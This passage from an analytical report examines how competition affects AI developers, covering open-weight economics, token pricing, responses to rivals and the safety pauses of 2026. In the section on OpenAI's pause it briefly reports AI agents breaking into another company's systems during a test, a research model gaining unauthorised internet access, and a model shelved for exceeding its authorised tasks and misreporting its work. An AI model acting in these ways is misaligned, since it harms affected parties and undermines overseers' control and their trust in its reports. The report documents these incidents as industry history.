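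Developers may also expect openness to improve their next models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to estimate what companies gain from openness. They found that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs. In their economic model, the rest of the return comes later, as the developer learns from what others do with its AI model and uses this to attract more users to the next one. This evidence is indirect, because Jamison and Yu chose the costs to make their economic model match how open companies actually were. The estimated long-term benefit is therefore largely whatever is needed to explain the companies' behavior.

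Competition can itself push a company to publish. The Decoder notes that the head of the Chinese company Baidu had argued for closed models before Baidu released open versions of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Researchers at Stanford attributed the change to pressure from successful open models. But competition can also make a company less open, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. Their model has an established developer, a customer that builds products on its AI model, and a new developer that arrives later. Being open makes the first developer's model easier to build on, but some of what it publishes also makes it easier to switch to the newcomer's. Working with a model also gives the customer experience that makes it cheaper to stay. The best strategy depends on how valuable that experience is:

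- **Not very valuable.** The customer will leave anyway, so the developer is fully open and charges a high price while it can.
- **Moderately valuable.** The developer can keep the customer, so it still charges a high price but publishes less, to make switching harder.
- **Very valuable.** The developer cuts its price so that the customer uses the model more and becomes attached to it. It can then afford to publish more again.

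A new rival can therefore lead an established developer to become more secretive or lower its prices, depending on how hard it is for customers to switch. The model leaves out research, so it can't show whether the developer would also work faster.

Governments have other motives. Lim and Wen (2026) report in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that China's president, Xi Jinping, committed the country to open-source models in July and described AI as an "international public good." Free models give China influence in countries that would otherwise depend on American companies. According to @IT, the government supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through an $8 billion fund and other measures. This support makes them resemble the subsidized entrant that stays in a race even when it loses money. However, The Decoder's account of the Stanford research suggests that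 DeepSeek made its breakthrough with little direct government help.

The supply of strong open models may not last. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but not those of its 2026 model, Muse Spark. Moonshot attached stricter terms to K3 than to K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model. @IT also reports that developers generally wait longer than they used to before publishing weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. According to Hindustan Times, China's government has considered limiting foreigners' access to its technology. These changes would not remove the models people have already downloaded, but they would make future ones less of a threat.

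### Followers at the frontier's heels

The lag between open and closed models is the best evidence on how fast followers catch up. When Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, the gap on its index grew only from about 7 points to 8, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open developers nearly kept pace with a fast-moving frontier. This would happen if they learned from each closed release, but also if all developers were drawing on the same published research.

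*How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for tests they have seen, and copied answers may help more with familiar problems than with new ones.

K3's gap with closed models varies between tasks. According to Mozilla, K3 came first in a test of building websites and almost matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at using a computer's command line, scoring 88.3 points against 88.8. But it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 rating points on professional work such as reports and analysis. If these ratings work in the usual way, judges would prefer Fable 5 about 63% of the time. A closed developer therefore faces a strong free rival for some customers and a much weaker one for others, as in the examples with different kinds of customers.

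### What happened to prices and spending

How much a leader can earn depends partly on its rivals' prices. In tests by Artificial Analysis, a task cost an average of $2.75 with Fable 5, $0.95 with K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model, Hindustan Times reported in July 2026. By October, DeepSeek was charging as little as $0.15 per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).

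K3 was much more expensive than other Chinese models. Moonshot priced it near Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout*. In August, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first such rise that Mozilla found for an open model. Usage was still growing quickly in October, when DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 60% more tokens in one week than in the week before, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. If chips are scarce, other hosts can't easily serve everyone at a lower price, so even an open model can sell for more than it costs to run.

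Usage figures differ depending on whether they count tokens or money. OpenRouter and Vercel run services that let software developers switch between hundreds of models. The OpenRouter figures below come from the company's head of insights, Peter Walker, in OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, and the Vercel figures come from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

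| Service, September 2026 | Open-weight models' share of tokens | Open-weight models' share of spending | Average price of a closed model's tokens, compared with an open one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | about 60% | 26% | about 4 times as high |
| Vercel | 71% | 23% | about 8 times as high |

Open-weight models processed only 7% of Vercel's tokens at the end of 2025. Their share reached 56% in August 2026, when the average price of a token on the service fell by 23.2%, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). Yet about three-quarters of spending on both services still goes to closed models.

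The share of tokens shows that open models are good enough for much work. The share of spending is better evidence of the leaders' incentives, and it suggests that customers still pay a lot for the best model when they need it. Both services attract people who like to compare models, so open models probably have a smaller share among companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Open models seem to compete with closed ones for at least some customers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research on one marketplace where the shares of open and closed models shifted with their relative prices and capabilities. American developers have responded with cheaper models, which Dong-A Ilbo describes as part of a growing price war. But half of the developers in Mozilla's survey use both kinds, so choosing an open model for simple jobs doesn't always mean giving up closed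 ones.

The fall in average prices overstates the damage to closed developers. On OpenRouter, the average price of a million tokens fell from $0.77 in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026, partly because customers moved simple work to cheaper models and partly because of discounts when a model rereads text it has already processed. Weekly usage rose from about half a trillion tokens to 164 trillion. Multiplying price by usage implies weekly spending rose about sixtyfold, from roughly $400,000 to $23 million, of which closed models received about $17 million. Some of this increase came from OpenRouter's growth. Still, it shows that a closed developer can earn more even as it loses share and prices fall, if cheaper AI makes people use much more of it. These figures exclude the cost of running the models, so they don't show what happened to profit margins.

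Investors seemed to see K3 as most dangerous to developers of similar models. Shares in Z.ai fell 28% after the announcement, and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open models, fell 16%, The Straits Times reports. The Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology companies fell only 1.5%. Technology shares were already falling across Asia, and OpenAI and Anthropic weren't yet publicly traded, so this is weak evidence about the leaders. But it fits the idea that a new open model hurts other open developers most, because they offer the least that the new model doesn't.

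Competition between the leaders has also shifted a lot of spending. At the start of 2026, Anthropic received about 80% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on Anthropic and OpenAI models. By September, the two companies' shares were almost equal.

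## How AI developers have responded to new and stronger rivals

Since late 2022, AI developers have changed their plans several times soon after a rival did something impressive. Most of them hurried, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also held back while close competitors carried on. In every case, something besides the rival could at least partly explain the developer's actions.

### Google after ChatGPT

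OpenAI had only a few hundred employees when it released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but its technology was about as good as Google's. A chatbot that answers questions could also take users away from Google's search engine. Google had shown its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it widely. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that a chatbot's mistakes could damage Google's reputation more than a startup's, CNBC reported.

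Later that month, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red." In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 new products that year, a "green lane" for quicker ethics reviews, and a reassessment of how much risk Google would accept. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21. In April it merged its two main AI research groups.

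The quicker reviews make this the clearest example of a developer giving up caution for speed after a rival's success. But Google also learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted a chatbot, and might have hurried for that reason even if OpenAI had closed the next day. Microsoft was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI and put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in February, so Google faced a much richer rival than OpenAI alone. Google first released technology it already had, so its response is better evidence about release dates than about the speed of research.

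Anthropic had made the opposite choice a few months earlier. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024), it finished training the first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back for internal safety tests because Dario Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race. ChatGPT came out about three months later and set one off anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars and can't have delayed the race by more than those few months.

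### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering. Its scores were close to those of o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier, and DeepSeek charged about a twenty-seventh as much per token. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (2025), Amodei said people were overreacting to the price, because the cost of a given level of ability had already been falling about fourfold a year and R1 was on that trend. He considered DeepSeek a new competitor, however, since it might now belong with the few companies able to train frontier models.

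Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X on January 27 that a new competitor was "invigorating" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases." Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, priced 63% below the model it replaced, and let people use it for free. In early February the company began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, after R1 had already displayed its own. In August OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

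The evidence that OpenAI brought releases forward is weak. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and planned to release it around the end of January, and Altman had said on January 17 that it was about two weeks away. The visible reasoning and the open-weight models look more like responses to DeepSeek, because OpenAI had resisted both.

R1 had little visible effect on developers' investment. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. But OpenAI and its partners kept their plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers over four years, which they had announced the day after R1 came out, too soon for it to be a response. By early February, Alphabet was planning to invest about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, mostly in computing. So a strong follower seems to have changed OpenAI's products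 within weeks without changing how much capacity it planned to build. This fits the earlier distinction between running costs, which a company can adjust quickly, and data centers, which take years to build.

Not every developer rushed its releases. That February, Anthropic's safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release for almost a week of tests, which found that the model was less capable than feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, notes that rivals were hurrying out their own models at the time and that Amodei called the delay painful. His comment suggests that competitive pressure was probably strong, though Anthropic was also completing a large funding round, which may have made the delay harder.

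### OpenAI after Google's gains in late 2025

In late 2025, OpenAI in turn responded to stronger competition from Google. Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks, and Google said its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users. On December 1, Altman declared OpenAI's own "code red". According to the Wall Street Journal, he told staff in a memo to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and postponed work on advertising and on AI agents for shopping and health.

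OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, a month after GPT-5.1. The Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the new model. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said it had been in development for months and the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week.

OpenAI responded mainly by moving staff from projects that might have earned money later to ChatGPT, which was in danger of losing customers. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, developers also shift resources within a fixed pool, but they take them from safety. Pressures other than Google may also have contributed to OpenAI's response. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, and OpenAI had promised to spend more than a trillion dollars on computing, so it needed ChatGPT to keep growing whoever its rivals were.

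### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers have also adopted safety policies that depend on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer." Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

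Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework similarly says, in looser terms, that whether the company adopts some protections may depend on whether others do. Anthropic's earlier policy let it lower its safeguards if a reckless competitor had already made the world so dangerous that Anthropic's own models would add little risk. In February 2026 Anthropic went further, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in an interview that it made little sense to commit unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead." Tech Trenches' skeptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) says Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same.

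Under these clauses, the number of rivals matters regardless of how close they are. One careless developer is enough to trigger the clauses, and a larger field is more likely to include one. If each rival independently had a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so is 19% with two rivals and 41% with five. OpenAI's last condition limits how far standards can fall. Two companies that both followed it couldn't both lower their standards in response to each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other.

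### OpenAI holds back a model

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Within months, each of the two leading companies had slowed down on its own to some extent.

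OpenAI was the first developer to pause. In August, after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From September 20 to October 1, it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorized tasks and in telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI held the model back even though Anthropic, its closest rival, launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, a launch reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over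 Safety Failures*.

That is evidence against the idea that a close rival always forces a developer to release, but OpenAI had other reasons to wait. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. Waiting may not have set OpenAI back much, either. It planned to train the same underlying model further, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

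### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's two essays

In September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, warning that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom on safety (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. A coordinated slowdown was attractive partly because no company would lose its commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead.

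Rivals welcomed the Anthropic CEO's proposal to slow down, with reservations. Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins," and Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook," according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

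On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would also slow down unilaterally. It postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei (2026) still opposed a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

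Amodei called six weeks substantial because the gaps between developers are small. American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Since GPT-4, the typical leading model has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for a little over six weeks.

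The delay looks much smaller as a way of buying time for safety. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. Waiting periods do more, if developers keep them up as AI takes over its own research:

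| Measure | Delay estimated by Lifland | Delay estimated by Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days in Lifland's estimate) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points | 126 days to superintelligence |

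The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's latest model, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent. They explain that a wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to a driver in thick fog near a cliff slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

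Such a short delay would also barely reduce a lab's chance of winning a race for one final prize. With Gan's inputs, a lab that arrived six weeks behind an equal rival would have a 47% chance of winning instead of 50%. If it arrived two or three days late, its chance would fall by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Anthropic is probably giving up more in the continuing market, where its next model may come out later and earn less. The decision is therefore some evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but weak evidence that it would give up the race.

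Outsiders also have little way to check the delay. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. In its October 26 filing for its stock-market listing, the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. That makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in the filing could bring legal trouble. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before Amodei's announcement, so it had a new product to sell while it waited.

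Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If he is right, Anthropic used part of its lead to be cautious, as in the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

### A White House accord without a speed limit

The companies' only joint commitment of 2026 covers safety checks but not the speed of development. On September 29, Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee check that the controls work. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors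 or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to keep advancing, express optimism and regulate themselves.

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. More safety work could even speed the labs up. If audits led all three labs in the model to raise safety's share of their compute from 5% to 25%, the labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, because each advance would be less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%, but adding a common rule on research to the same safety work would lower it to about 4%.

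Gan is right that the accord doesn't limit speed, but the model probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up in response. It assumes that labs take the extra research compute from customers without caring about the lost revenue, which real companies do care about. The model also leaves out the most direct way an audit could slow a developer, by finding a fault that stops a release. OpenAI had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing because its own tests found such a fault. Whether outside auditors will do the same depends on how independent they are, which the accord doesn't settle.

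### Whether a safety-minded newcomer slows the race

Anthropic is the best-known case of a new rival founded for the sake of safety. Former OpenAI employees started it in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI for the lead. People disagree about whether it has made the race safer or only sped it up.

Amodei argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top," in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, Amodei writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. There is some outside evidence of imitation. Anthropic promised in 2023 not to release models above certain levels of ability without adequate safeguards, and TIME reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published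 similar policies. But the companies that adopted such policies later added clauses about careless rivals that made the policies easier to loosen, which shows the limits of a race to the top.

Amodei concedes that this strategy works best for the leading company, although one in second place could still set a weaker example. He also acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. Another complaint is that Anthropic makes building dangerous technology look respectable. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the commentator Liron Shapira as saying that Anthropic's work "makes it okay for anybody to build AI." Rob Miles, debating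 Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but would have preferred nobody to be moving toward superintelligence.

Anthropic has almost certainly made the contest for the lead closer. GPT-4's long lead ended around March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, which beat GPT-4 on some measures. Leads have been short since. It is less clear that Anthropic sped up AI progress overall. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have helped OpenAI advance faster, and Google would still have been competing.

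In theory, a cautious entrant can lead other developers to race less, as the government-backed entrant does in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. That entrant puts safety ahead of speed, whereas Anthropic has tried to stay at the frontier. Anthropic seems to have improved safety practices but has probably also sped up development, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

### What these cases can show

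Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved in 2025 without DeepSeek. TheNEAREST substitute is a company's earlier schedule, and some well-known reactions appear smaller when compared with it. OpenAI had promised o3-mini for the end of January before R1 was released, and according to Simo, GPT-5.2 was already well advanced when Altman declared the code red. Changes that a company had previously resisted, such as Google's quicker ethics reviews, are better evidence that a rival mattered.

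The best-known cases are also a biased sample. Journalists write about a leader's alarm when a strong rival appears, but rarely about the many weaker developers it ignores. The rivals in all these cases were at or near the frontier, but that doesn't prove that weak rivals have no effect. The effects of the number of rivals and their strength also can't be separated in these cases, because new rivals arrived as AI models improved and investment grew.

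Public statements are even harder to interpret. Altman's promise to bring releases forward also reassured investors and customers while Nvidia's shares were collapsing. Amodei announced the pretraining delay 11 days after Anthropic's listing, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. Some of that rise probably came from index funds that had to buy the stock, but investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss. Karpf (2026) had already noted in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A developer in the lead may sincerely fear the technology and still benefit from rules that preserve the current ranking.

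Faster progress doesn't prove that developers are racing harder. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that around 80% of the speedup probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Better AI tools could have produced most of that speedup even without a new rival.
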